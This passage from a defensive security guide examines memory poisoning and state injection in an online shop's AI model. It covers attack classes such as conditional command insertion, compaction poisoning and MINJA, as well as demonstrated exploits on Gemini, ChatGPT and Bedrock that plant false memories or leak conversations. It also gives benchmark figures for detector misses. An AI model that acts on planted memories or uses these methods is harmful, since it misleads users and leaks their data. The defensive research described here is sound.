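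Spring AI had two flaws in how it handled these identifiers. If an application accepted the identifier from the user, an attacker could put filter logic in it and read other people's chat histories, according to Spring's *VectorStoreChatMemoryAdvisor conversation scoping can lead to cross-tenant memory exfiltration* (2026). If an application gave no identifier, Spring AI used a default one, which could expose one user's data to another without any injection. The fix in Spring's *CVE-2026-41712* (2026) removes the default, so applications that relied on it now get an error, which would be much better for the shop than showing Jonas what Maria wrote.

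An ownership check can also pass when a session contains another user's data. Under heavy load, the agent framework Agno could save one user's session state in another user's session, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-64168*. If that happened to the shop, Maria would open her own session and find Jonas's data. A MAC wouldn't help if the server had computed it after the mix-up. The shop can guard against this by also storing the customer number inside the state and comparing it with the row's owner on every save and load.

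### Separating tenants and business data

Suppose a software company runs the assistant for both the household shop and a pharmacy. Each business is a tenant, a customer whose data the company must keep separate from other customers' data. A condition such as `tenant_id = $1` keeps the data separate only if nobody can change the query. Tenable's *TRA-2026-36* demonstrates an injection flaw with a search that should have returned one tenant's two documents. With an injected filter key, the search returned all five documents from three tenants.

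Giving each tenant its own database and database account limits an injection attack to one tenant's data, but the company then has more databases to update, back up and monitor. If that is too expensive, row-level security can separate tenants inside a shared database, as long as users can't choose which tenant's rows the database lets them access.

The shop's assistant also writes its own SQL to answer questions about `orders`. The database account, or role, that runs those queries should have no access to memories or checkpoints. In PostgreSQL, the shop can put the state tables in one schema, which is a named group of tables, and the business tables in another:

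```sql
REVOKE ALL ON SCHEMA agent_state FROM PUBLIC, query_role;
REVOKE ALL ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA agent_state FROM PUBLIC, query_role;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA shop TO query_role;
GRANT SELECT ON shop.orders TO query_role;
```

If hostile text leads the model to write a query for Jonas's conversations, PostgreSQL rejects it. The query role also can't forge a checkpoint. These commands don't help if `query_role` is a superuser, owns the state tables or is a member of another role that can read them. SQLite has no user accounts, so the state must be kept in a separate file that the process running generated queries has no permission to open.

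The separation should work in the other direction too. The account that loads checkpoints doesn't need to read `orders`, and without that access, an injection in the history search can't reveal what customers bought. In exchange, the shop has to manage two sets of credentials, plus a separate account for any report that combines conversations with orders.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor can look for each safeguard on a test copy of the system, using invented customers:

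| Safeguard | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| Bound values | The code builds query text by joining strings or filling in a template with anything except constants. |
| Fixed list of names | A request with an invented filter name produces a database error or a normal result instead of a refusal. |
| Plain data types | The settings allow pickle or a custom decoding function, LangGraph's strict mode is off, or the logs contain warnings about unregistered types. |
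| MAC before decoding | After the auditor changes one byte of a saved checkpoint, the server resumes from it or reports a decoding error instead of a failed tag. |
| Ownership check | One test customer sends another's session identifier and receives any of the conversation. |
| Separate tenants | A single database account can read two tenants' rows, and only a filter in the application keeps them apart. |
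| Separate roles | The role for generated queries can read or write a checkpoint or memory table when the auditor logs in with it. |

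## Finding every route into long-term memory

Database access controls keep outsiders from writing to the memory table, but the assistant has permission to write there and may save something a stranger wrote. Before the shop can decide which memories to accept, it needs a list of every route outside text can take into the table. A summariser that runs when a session ends is easier to miss in the code than a "save to memory" tool.

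### Four ways an assistant writes memories

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. The channels differ in what triggers a write and what determines its content.

An **explicit instruction** can write to long-term memory. When Maria types "Remember that I'm out on Fridays", the assistant stores that fact. Her message triggers the write and supplies the content. A similar sentence in a courier's email can do the same if the assistant reads it.

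Under a **standing policy**, the developers' instructions tell the assistant to save anything relevant or important. The model checks each new piece of text against the policy without anyone having to ask. The vaguer the policy, the easier it is for an outsider to write text that qualifies.

**Compaction.** Some agents keep the compaction summary as long-term memory, and compaction may also run when a session ends. The summariser reads Maria's messages alongside emails and web pages, usually with no instruction to treat them differently. An outsider can also influence when compaction runs, because a long enough email will fill the context.

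**Turning experience into a procedure.** After finishing a task, the agent saves the steps as a reusable skill. It may do this because the task was new, because it recovered from an error or because the user corrected it. If a web page led the agent to take a bad step, that step goes into the procedure too. Some agents revise their procedures after each use and treat any step that ran without an error as confirmed, which further entrenches the bad step.

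The instruction determines what is saved in the first channel, while the model chooses what to save in the other three. Dash and colleagues found that agents typically have no check between deciding to save something and saving it.

### Listing the shop's routes

A route into long-term memory consists of a source of text and a channel that can store it. To find these routes, an auditor can start by searching the code for every function that adds or changes a memory, including overnight jobs that merge old entries. For each function, the auditor notes what triggers it, what text is in the model's context when it runs, and who can add to that text.

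*MEMORY Wins All* (2026), a paper on attacks through social media posts, distinguishes how false content reaches the writer from how the instruction to save it does. In the shop, an outsider's forged courier email can supply a false delivery rule while the developers' own standing policy supplies the instruction to save it. An auditor who looks only for outsiders' commands to save something would miss that route.

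| Source of text | Who can put words into it | How it could become a memory |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | The customer, someone using her account, or whoever made a link that fills in the message | Explicit instruction, standing policy or compaction |
| Forwarded email or attachment | Anyone who can send the customer a file | Any of the same three |
| Tracking page or product review | The courier, a supplier or another customer | Any of the same three |
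| Message from another agent | Anyone whose text that agent has read | Any of the same three |
| Record of a finished task | Everyone whose text influenced the task | A new or revised procedure |
| Existing memory | Whoever supplied the original entry | A later summary or merge, which may lose the original source |

The code may not reveal every route, particularly if the shop uses another company's memory product. On a test copy, the auditor can put a different harmless, invented fact into each source, such as a name for the warehouse cat. After several sessions, including one long enough to trigger compaction, the auditor can search the memory store to see which facts were saved. A missing fact doesn't rule out its source as a route, because the model may save it next time.

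### Six attacks, with and without a visible instruction

Dash and colleagues sort attacks on these channels into six classes:

| Attack class | What the attacker does | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | Puts a command to remember something in a page, file or email | Explicit instruction |
| Conditional command insertion | Asks the assistant to save something if the user later gives an ordinary reply, such as "yes" | Explicit instruction |
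| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | Repeats a false claim in several places so that the summariser takes it to be important | Compaction |
| Policy-conformant fact injection | States a falsehood that looks like the kind of fact the policy asks the assistant to save | Standing policy |
| False precedent insertion | Invents a record of a successful past task that includes a harmful step | Standing policy |
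| Skill-procedure insertion | Gets a harmful step into a task that the agent then saves as a procedure | Experience to procedure |

The first three are "strong-signal" attacks, because the text contains a pattern that a filter could in principle recognise. The others are "weak-signal" attacks. For example, a supplier's document might state that refunds above £50 no longer need a colleague's approval. The statement contains no command and looks like an ordinary policy update, so only someone who knows the shop's actual rule could tell that it is false. Detectors built for prompt injection miss more weak-signal attacks than strong-signal ones.

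The boundary isn't entirely clear. Dash and colleagues count compaction poisoning as strong-signal, but some versions in their dataset work the repeated claim into a document's normal prose.

False statements can do a lot of harm even when nobody has tailored them to a particular victim. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), false statements made up 1.2% of the stored material and removed two-thirds of the memory's value, though they contained no instructions for the assistant to follow.

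### Why a successful write is only half an attack

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark called MPBench, which measures whether the poison gets into memory and whether it affects a later session. It has 3,240 attack cases: 240 for skill-procedure insertion and 600 for each of the other classes. The tasks cover seven areas, including email, web browsing, calendars and running code.

In each case, the agent gets an ordinary task, and the hostile text is somewhere in the material it has to read. After the session, a separate model checks whether the agent's memory contains the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it. In a new session, the agent then gets a question about a related subject, and the researchers check whether its answer or actions follow the planted entry. They calculate how often this happens only for cases where the write succeeded.

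They tested two agents, OpenClaw and Nous Research's Hermes, with default memory settings and the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the table below, "influence" is how often a successful write had a later influence, and "overall" is the product of the two measured rates.

| Attack class | OpenClaw write | OpenClaw influence | OpenClaw overall | Hermes write | Hermes influence | Hermes overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
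| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Compaction poisoning | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| False fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Skill procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |
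| Average of the classes | 34.25% | 17.40% | 5.4% | 66.67% | 64.70% | 42.7% |

For the conditional command on OpenClaw, the calculation is

$$0.6789 \times 0.1379 \approx 0.094.$$

About 9.4% of the conditional command attacks both got into memory and influenced the next session, compared with 8.1% of the explicit command attacks. Judged by writes alone, the conditional command looks almost four times as dangerous. Attacks can also rank differently on the two measures. On Hermes, compaction poisoning gets into memory most often, but the conditional command has the higher overall rate.

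Hermes stored about twice as many of the attacks as OpenClaw, and its overall rate was about eight times as high. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' design, since both used the same model. Hermes has a more permissive policy on what to save, and it compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, a limit that one long email could reach. The policy matters most for attacks without a visible instruction, such as false facts, of which Hermes stored 64.50% and OpenClaw 8.33%.

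The agents also read their memories differently. Hermes copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a poisoned entry is already there when the user asks a question. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool, so an entry can go unread. The shop could copy OpenClaw's design, but its assistant would then sometimes fail to look up a preference that Maria expects it to know.

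A test with a single follow-up session can understate the harm an entry eventually does if it stays in the store. If each related conversation gave the conditional command an independent 13.79% chance of working on OpenClaw, the chance of at least one success in ten conversations would be about 77%. The chances probably aren't independent, because an agent that ignores an entry once may keep ignoring it.

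The percentages may not carry over to the shop, because Dash and colleagues tested only one model. For email, Slack and web browsing, they also gave the agent the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted instead of letting it fetch the text with a tool. That label may have made the agent more careful. The comparison between the agents is more useful than either agent's score. Yang and colleagues also found large differences between memory systems, though they poisoned all the systems they tested.

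### When the attacker is another customer

MPBench doesn't cover memory that several users share or attackers who are themselves users. The shop has to consider both if its assistant applies what it learns from one customer's return to another's.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called MINJA that needs only an ordinary user's access. It targets agents that save past questions with the reasoning used to answer them, and retrieve similar records as worked examples. The attacker wants the agent to treat a question about one thing as a question about another. In an online shop, the agent could then send buyers of one product to a different one.

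The attacker asks a normal question about the product and adds a false explanation of why the agent should use the other product instead. The agent follows the explanation and saves its reasoning. The attacker then asks again with a shorter explanation, and the agent fills in the missing part from its saved records. Eventually the stored question looks like one any customer might ask, and only the reasoning saved with it includes the switch to the other product. When a real customer asks something similar, the agent retrieves the record and repeats that reasoning.

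Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on a shopping agent, a hospital-records agent and a general question-answering agent, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries and 76.8% of the later test questions produced the intended malicious reasoning. The rate for test questions ranged from 57.0% on one set of hospital records to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o.

The agents had very little real experience to draw on. The shopping and question-answering agents started with empty memories, and the hospital agent started with four records. Other users asked questions during the attack, but none about the victim.

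*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on a hospital agent whose memory already held six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient. Compared with an empty memory, these records cut the attack's success rate from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to zero with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The genuine records took up places in the context that poisoned ones could have filled, and they showed the model how to answer correctly.

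This protection weakened when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, and attack success rose to 38% with GPT-4o-mini and 27.27% with Llama. The Llama agent had been accepting almost all the poisoned records even when its answers were correct. A shop that tests its assistant with three retrieved memories and later raises the limit to ten could therefore activate previously harmless entries.

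Sunil and colleagues argue that real hospital systems, with millions of records, would make the attack much harder, but they tested only one pair of patients and one question. When Dong and colleagues added up to 100 unrelated queries, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of hospital records but stayed above 80% on the other set and in the shopping test. The total number of records may matter less than how many concern the victim. For example, a newly listed kettle has no genuine records, while one the shop has sold for years probably has many.

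Keeping each customer's memory separate stops attackers from using this route from their own accounts. It doesn't help if an attacker takes over Maria's account. It also prevents the assistant from using what it learned from Jonas's return to help Maria.

### Documents that plant a memory for later

A false memory from a document or an email, like the one Maria forwarded, can lie unused for weeks until a related conversation brings it up. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, call this sleeper memory poisoning. They had one model write candidate attack text and another explain why it failed, repeating this until they had a template that worked with many documents and false memories. They could also reword the false memory to resemble questions the user was likely to ask, which makes a similarity search more likely to retrieve it.

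They tested the template on 700 pairs of documents and false memories. In 500 pairs the memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or similar matters, and in the other 200 it concerned actions the agent should take. These are the results for assistants that write their own memories with a tool:

| Model | Stored a false preference or belief | Stored a false memory about actions | Acted on it in a related task, once retrieved |
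|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much better at refusing to store false memories about actions, but it still acted on most of the ones it retrieved for a related task. All six models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently.

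The software around the model also made a large difference. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when it ran in a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, which presented documents and the memory tool differently. When a separate memory manager decided what to save, the rate of storing false preferences and beliefs fell from 99.8% to 75.0%. The shop therefore has to test its own setup, since a published score for the same model may not apply to it.

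Poisoned memories mostly affected conversations on related subjects. The manager retrieved 94–98% of memories about actions when the new task was related and 13–18% when it wasn't. When Pulipaka and colleagues combined all the stages, 41.0–73.9% of attacks on preferences and beliefs succeeded in related conversations, depending on the model, compared with 3.0–66.0% of attacks on actions. In unrelated conversations, neither rate exceeded 5%. An auditor who plants a false delivery preference and then tests it with an unrelated question, such as one about kettle descaler, could easily conclude that the assistant is safe.

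The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three live web services. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory 24 times, and Kimi 22 times. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded, so the figures confirm that real products were vulnerable but don't measure how often a new attack would work.

An attacker can also spread a false memory over several documents. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested cases where each stored entry looks harmless but the entries cause harm when read together. For the shop, one entry might mention a second returns centre, another might describe it as faster, and a third might give the attacker's address for it. In other cases, a single entry has no effect until a particular task, such as the end-of-month accounts.

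The benchmark has 1,227 cases, in which the poison arrives through user input, tool results or messages from other agents. Without defences, poisoned memory produced the attacker's intended behaviour in 54.67% (GPT-4o) to 66.87% (GPT-5) of cases across ten models. With clean memory, all ten gave the right result more than 91% of the time, so ordinary quality tests would not have revealed the weakness.

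### Attacks in use and attacks in demonstrations

Companies have already tried to plant memories in the assistants of people who visit their websites. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different memory-planting prompts from 31 companies. The links were typically behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in, telling it to write a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source.

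Microsoft saw these attempts in actual use, but it didn't measure how many memories the assistants stored. It reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier behaviour. The companies behind the attempts were all real businesses, and some of the sites gave health or financial advice. Anyone can copy the method, because free tools generate the buttons, which are advertised as a way to get into an assistant's memory.

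The prompt arrives as the user's own message, so a rule that lets only users create memories wouldn't stop it. If the shop's chat page accepts a pre-filled message in a link, the software should show the message to Maria and wait for her to press send. It should also record that the text came from a link, since she may press send without reading the text.

The other three cases are demonstrations by security researchers, who reported no victims. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack through compaction. The researchers built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service that can summarise each session and add the summary to later ones.

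The user asked the assistant to read a web page that contained hidden instructions. Amazon's summarising prompt used tags to mark where the conversation began and ended, and the page included forged copies of those tags. These made the hidden instructions look like part of the prompt's instructions for writing the summary, rather than part of the conversation. The assistant's reply to the user looked normal. Several days later, the user booked a trip, and the assistant completed the booking as usual but also sent the details to the attacker's server.

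Unit 42 had left Amazon's Guardrails, an optional filter, switched off. Amazon replied that turning on the filter's protection against prompt attacks would stop this attack, and Unit 42 agrees that Amazon's built-in protections can mitigate it. The demonstration is still a good reason to check the summariser separately, because someone watching only the conversation would have seen nothing wrong when the memory was poisoned.

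Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated attacks on two consumer products on his blog, Embrace The Red. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025) describes one of them, which used conditional command insertion. Google's Gemini generally refused to use its memory tool while it was processing an untrusted document. Rehberger's document therefore made Gemini end its summary with an instruction to save false facts about the user if they replied with a common word such as "yes", followed by a question that invited that reply. When the user gave it, Gemini treated saving the facts as the user's request.

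Google rated the likelihood and impact as low. The attack works only if the user opens a hostile document and keeps talking to Gemini, which shows a notice when it saves a memory. Rehberger accepts that the attack resembles phishing but argues that the harm to an individual could be significant. In the shop's case, Maria's "yes" should authorise a memory only if the software has shown her the exact entry it will save.

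Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* (2024) demonstrated a more damaging attack on ChatGPT's Mac app. A web page planted a memory that made ChatGPT add an invisible image to its replies. To load the image, the app contacted the attacker's server and included the user's messages in the image's address. Because the instruction was in memory, the leak continued in every new conversation.

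OpenAI had closed Rehberger's first report, which covered only false memories, as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. After he showed that a memory could leak whole conversations, OpenAI fixed the app in September 2024. The fix blocked the images, but at the time of Rehberger's post a website could still make ChatGPT store any memory.

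## Deciding which memories to accept

The shop can make poisoning harder by having the model only propose new memories and letting ordinary code decide what happens to them. The code identifies where each entry came from, checks it against a short list of what the assistant may store, and labels it. It then accepts, quarantines or refuses the entry, or asks the customer about it. A quarantined entry stays in the database, but the software doesn't retrieve it for replies unless a colleague releases it.

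### The admission procedure

The code should determine each memory's source from the channel that delivered the text, such as a logged-in customer's chat box or the program that imports emails, because the model's own description of the source isn't reliable enough. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a study of approval prompts, included a memory write that the agent attributed to a user's request. The write succeeded under every approval method because the policy didn't require anyone's approval for it.

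Three trust levels are enough for the shop. "Staff" covers text that logged-in colleagues enter, and "customer" covers text that a logged-in customer types. Everything else is "outside", including forwarded emails, web pages and messages prefilled by a link. The level describes the channel the text came through, not whether the text is true, so the code can assign it without judging the content. In Aegis, the open-source memory system that *Utility Under Attack* examines, a writer can lower the trust level of its own entry but can't raise it. The shop needs the same rule, or the sender of a hostile email could claim to be staff.

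The list of permitted memories might look like this:

| Kind of memory | Lowest trust level accepted | If the source falls short |
|---|---|---|
| One customer's delivery preferences or address | Customer, for her own account | Ask that customer |
| Permission for someone else to ask about her orders | Customer, for her own account | Refuse |
| General facts, such as the courier's delivery days | Staff | Quarantine |
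| Steps in a procedure | Staff | Quarantine |
| Refund limits | None, because they belong in the developers' instructions | Refuse |
| Parcel status and past orders | None, because the assistant can look them up | Refuse |
| Anything else | None | Refuse |

A narrow list makes the assistant less useful, because it will forget some things that Maria would like it to remember. Zang, Cao and colleagues measured this trade-off with 11 models in *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026). They let the memory software store a growing share of each interaction, starting with what the model rated most useful. The attack success rate generally stayed below 10% until the share reached half, but rose to 37–64% when the software could store everything. With clean memory, the assistants gave more correct answers as the share grew.

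The model still has to label each memory it proposes by type, and hostile text could lead it to label a refund rule as a delivery preference. Fixed fields limit this risk. If the field for days when Maria is out accepts only the names of weekdays, nobody can hide a refund rule in it.

### What the record contains

Suppose Maria types "Remember that I'm out on Fridays". Later in the same session, she forwards the email claiming that she wants all her parcels sent to a pick-up point across town. The model proposes a memory from each:

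| Field | Honest entry | Planted entry |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Out on Fridays | Send all parcels to the pick-up point |
| Kind | Delivery preference | Delivery preference |
| Source | Chat box | Forwarded email |
| Author | Customer 4471 | Unknown sender |
| Session | M-322 | M-322 |
| Parent entries | Message 4 | Email attached to message 6 |
| Time | 3 June, 10:02 | 3 June, 10:09 |
| Trust level | Customer | Outside |
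| Status | Confirmed | Proposed |
| Decision | Accept | Ask Maria |

The code accepts the Friday entry because Maria may set her own delivery preferences. The other claim came from outside, so the code has to ask her. Maria forwarded the email but didn't write it, so the record needs to name the author as well as the session. If she pastes the email into the chat box instead, the software can't distinguish it from a message she typed unless the chat page records the paste.

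The status field keeps suggestions separate from facts. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two agents stored after conversations in which users never acknowledged some of the agents' proposals. When the agents stored these proposals, they recorded 86–100% of them as confirmed information or facts about the user. If the assistant offers Maria a pick-up point and she ignores the offer, the entry's status should stay "proposed".

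When the shop removes a bad memory, it can use the parent entries to find whatever else came from it. Some records also need an expiry date. The shop should compute a MAC over the whole record. Otherwise, as *MemLineage* (2026) points out, someone who can write to the store could change an entry's label.

### Why a summary takes the lowest trust level

Suppose compaction turns Maria's session into "Maria is out on Fridays and prefers the pick-up point." The model wrote that sentence, and nothing in it looks like a stranger's claim. If the code labels it "customer" because most of the session was Maria's, the email's claim gains her authority. A summary therefore has to take the lowest trust level among its inputs:

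$$T(e) = \min_{p \in P(e)} T(p)$$

Here $T$ is the trust level, $e$ is the new entry and $P(e)$ is the set of its parents. Outside text has trust level 0, customer text 1 and staff text 2. The summary's parents are Maria's message and the email, so its trust level is $\min(1, 0) = 0$ and it counts as outside text.

The parents have to include everything the model could read when it wrote the entry, including retrieved memories, because nobody can reliably tell which parts the model used. But then, if the email was already in the context when the model saved Maria's remark about Fridays, it would lower that remark's trust level too. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, warns that giving a whole session the lowest label of anything in it makes most of the memory unusable, so it labels each entry separately.

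The shop can do this by extracting memories from Maria's own messages in a separate model call that leaves out the email and any reply that drew on it. The Friday entry then has only her message as a parent. The extra call costs money, and the model can't interpret a message such as "yes, the second one", which depends on the rest of the conversation. In that case, the code would have to prompt her to clarify or save nothing.

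### Keeping outside text from triggering a write

Information-flow rules attach a label to each piece of data and check that label before the data moves. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes them for memory writes, retrieved entries and tool results. For the shop, a strict version would switch off the memory tool whenever outside text is in the context.

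The rule has to last longer than one turn, because Rehberger's attack on Gemini was triggered by the user's next reply. The tool should stay off until the outside text, and everything derived from it, has left the context. Maria's own preferences can still reach memory through the separate call.

This protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it also works against a politely worded lie. But it also blocks honest text. If Maria forwards a genuine notice about a new parcel room in her building, the assistant can't save it without her approval. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) similarly argues that treating all derived content as untrusted could prevent much of an agent's useful work.

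*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes a rule that lets outside text into memory but limits the actions it can lead to. Each entry keeps the trust level of its origin, even after it is rewritten. The assistant can use an outside entry as grounds to make a payment or change settings only if two independent trusted sources support the entry or the user approves that exact action.

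Louck tested this rule on eight models against direct attacks and against "laundering", which hides an entry's untrusted origin. Laundering can happen when the agent summarises the text, when a trusted tool repeats it, or when an attacker plants the same claim several times to imitate independent support.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
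| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the content for trust | 0% | 68% |
| Tracking what each entry was derived from | 0% | 47% |
| Information-flow rules within one session | 84% | 68% |
| Louck's fixed origin labels | 0% | 0% |

The single-session rules follow two earlier systems, CaMeL and Fides, which Louck treats as assuming that memory is clean. Fides erases its labels at the end of each run, according to *MemLineage*. The result is therefore a reason to save the labels with the memories, but it provides little evidence about how well CaMeL and Fides protect a single run.

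Louck's figure of zero depends on the software labelling every source correctly. It also covers only actions with consequences, so a false memory can still distort an answer. Without the route for confirming outside information, the agents' success at ordinary tasks fell from 96% to 77%.

### What detectors catch

Detectors look for signs of an attack in the text itself. Dash and colleagues ran four prompt-injection detectors on MPBench:

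| Detector | Attacks caught | Honest inputs flagged | Caught with a visible instruction | Caught without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |

PromptArmor, which used a 70-billion-parameter model, did best but still missed more than half of the attacks that contained no visible instruction. Adapting the detectors to memory poisoning raised PIGuard's detection rate to 47.67%, but also raised its false alarm rate to 5.33% and made PromptArmor slightly worse on both measures.

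Even a false-alarm rate of 1% produces a lot of work when attacks are rare. Suppose the assistant reads 10,000 inputs and 10 of them are poisoned. PromptArmor would catch about 7 and miss 3. It would also flag about 100 of the 9,990 honest inputs:

$$10 \times 0.6767 \approx 7, \qquad 9{,}990 \times 0.01 \approx 100.$$

Only about one flagged input in 16 would be an attack, so a flag is a better reason to quarantine an entry than to refuse it. The shop then needs someone to read the quarantined entries. If none of the 10 attacks contained a visible instruction, PromptArmor would catch about 4.

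Wording can matter even more than these averages suggest. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) ran PromptArmor with a ChatGPT model on their own attacks. It detected 85% of the attacks phrased as orders but only 6% of those phrased as polite requests or false facts. In *Utility Under Attack*, a screen that caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections rejected none of 360 plainly worded false memories.

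### Scoring each proposal

Sunil and colleagues tried giving each proposed memory a trust score between 0 and 1. A guard model assesses whether the agent's output is safe, relevant and correct, and further checks look for dangerous code and known attack phrases. The software stores only entries with a high enough score, and lowers the scores as entries age.

Sunil and colleagues tested the method on a hospital agent with 101 attacks that tried to redirect one patient's records to another. With GPT-4o-mini, the software rejected all 23 proposed memories, including legitimate ones. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 proposals, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. Every accepted entry had a score of 1.0, so raising the threshold wouldn't have helped. They conclude that the defence worked as a "confidence filter" rather than a security filter.

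The same method did better in Gao and colleagues' broader MemPoison benchmark, where it cut how often poisoned memory produced the attacker's intended behaviour from 62.55% to 27.27%. That rate is still too high for a shop to rely on the score alone.

Torres and colleagues use a more detailed checklist in a defence called AM-Sentry. In its strictest version, a model gives each proposal seven scores from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. Ordinary code rejects the proposal if its score for potential harm is below 0.6. Otherwise, the code calculates

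$$F = 0.6\,C + 0.4\,N.$$

$C$ is the average of the scores for sensitive data and source trust. $N$ is the average of the other four scores, which rate whether the entry contradicts other memories, contains instructions, can be verified and has a clear future use. The code rejects any entry with $F$ below 0.4. A second model then reviews the scores and source details for signs that the text manipulated the first model.

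A memory from a bad source can still pass the calculation. An email from a stranger scores 0 for source, but if it contains nothing sensitive, $C$ is 0.5 and the email passes when $N$ is at least 0.25. The defence then depends on the harm score and the second model. The shop's list is stricter, because no other score can make up for the wrong source.

Torres and colleagues tested AM-Sentry with 16 email and calendar attacks on five memory systems. Without a defence, about 98% of the attacks reached memory. The strictest policy reduced this to about 15% on average with three of the four models, but Llama 3.1 8B still admitted 77%. They then added a second screen that checks memories when the assistant retrieves them. With both screens, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded on average with the three stronger models, and 20% with Llama.

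The defence reduced usefulness only slightly in the main test. The strictest policy or the retrieval screen typically lowered F1, a measure of how closely answers match the correct ones, by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. ExpeL, one of the other memory systems, lost more as the policy became stricter. The test covered a simulated working week with 32 events. The attackers didn't know about the defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better. AM-Sentry also needs up to two model calls for each proposal.

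Trust levels can also affect which memories the assistant retrieves, but the weighting is hard to get right. Aegis adds a weighted trust value to each entry's similarity to the question. An outside entry can overtake one from the user's own conversation if its advantage in similarity is greater than

$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s},$$

where $w_t$ is the weight for trust, $w_s$ the weight for similarity and 0.7 the difference in trust value between the two entries. The default weights, 0.15 and 0.60, give a margin of 0.175. The false memories in *Utility Under Attack* had an advantage of 0.32 because the attacker worded them like the questions, so the defence had almost no effect.

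Weights of 0.35 and 0.45 raised the margin to 0.544, and accuracy under attack rose from 30% to 47.5%. But when the correct information also came from outside, the same weights hid all of it, and accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. The paper suggests instead limiting how many outside entries can enter the context, but doesn't test this.

### Entries that become harmful later

Checking entries one at a time can also miss attacks that are split across several memories, like the one about a second returns centre, or that have no effect until the assistant performs a particular task.

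Gao and colleagues measured how often such attacks changed the assistant's behaviour, averaged over ten models:

| Defence | One harmful entry | Several entries combined | Entry with a later trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Consistency check before storage | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| Ranking by source reliability at retrieval | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% |
| Storage check, retrieval ranking and anomaly filter | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |

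The consistency check stopped most attacks that used a single harmful entry but was much weaker against other attacks. A stricter filter would also block many legitimate entries, because they look no more plausible than the harmful ones. Combining three defences worked best and lowered accuracy with clean memory only slightly, from 94.40% to 93.77%.

The shop's list helps here because it doesn't depend on an entry looking dangerous. General facts about returns centres must come from staff, so the code quarantines every fragment from an email. For customer preferences, the code could also check each proposal together with the existing entries on the same subject. This check might reveal the attack when the last fragment arrives.

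### Asking the customer

Before accepting a memory, the assistant can ask the customer to confirm it. A customer can say whether she wants her parcels sent across town, which a detector can't determine. Asking also keeps honest information that stricter rules would reject. But she can't confirm a refund rule, and a dishonest customer will confirm a memory he planted himself.

Asking users to confirm every memory would soon become tiresome. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users. In the conversations where ChatGPT saved anything, it saved a memory about once every 11 user messages. Users had explicitly requested only 4% of the memories, although 84% were directly grounded in what they had said. Most questions about such memories would therefore interrupt people to confirm something accurate.

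People who see too many approval prompts may stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompts didn't explain what the action would do.

Better prompts help, but people still miss a lot. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one type of prompt:

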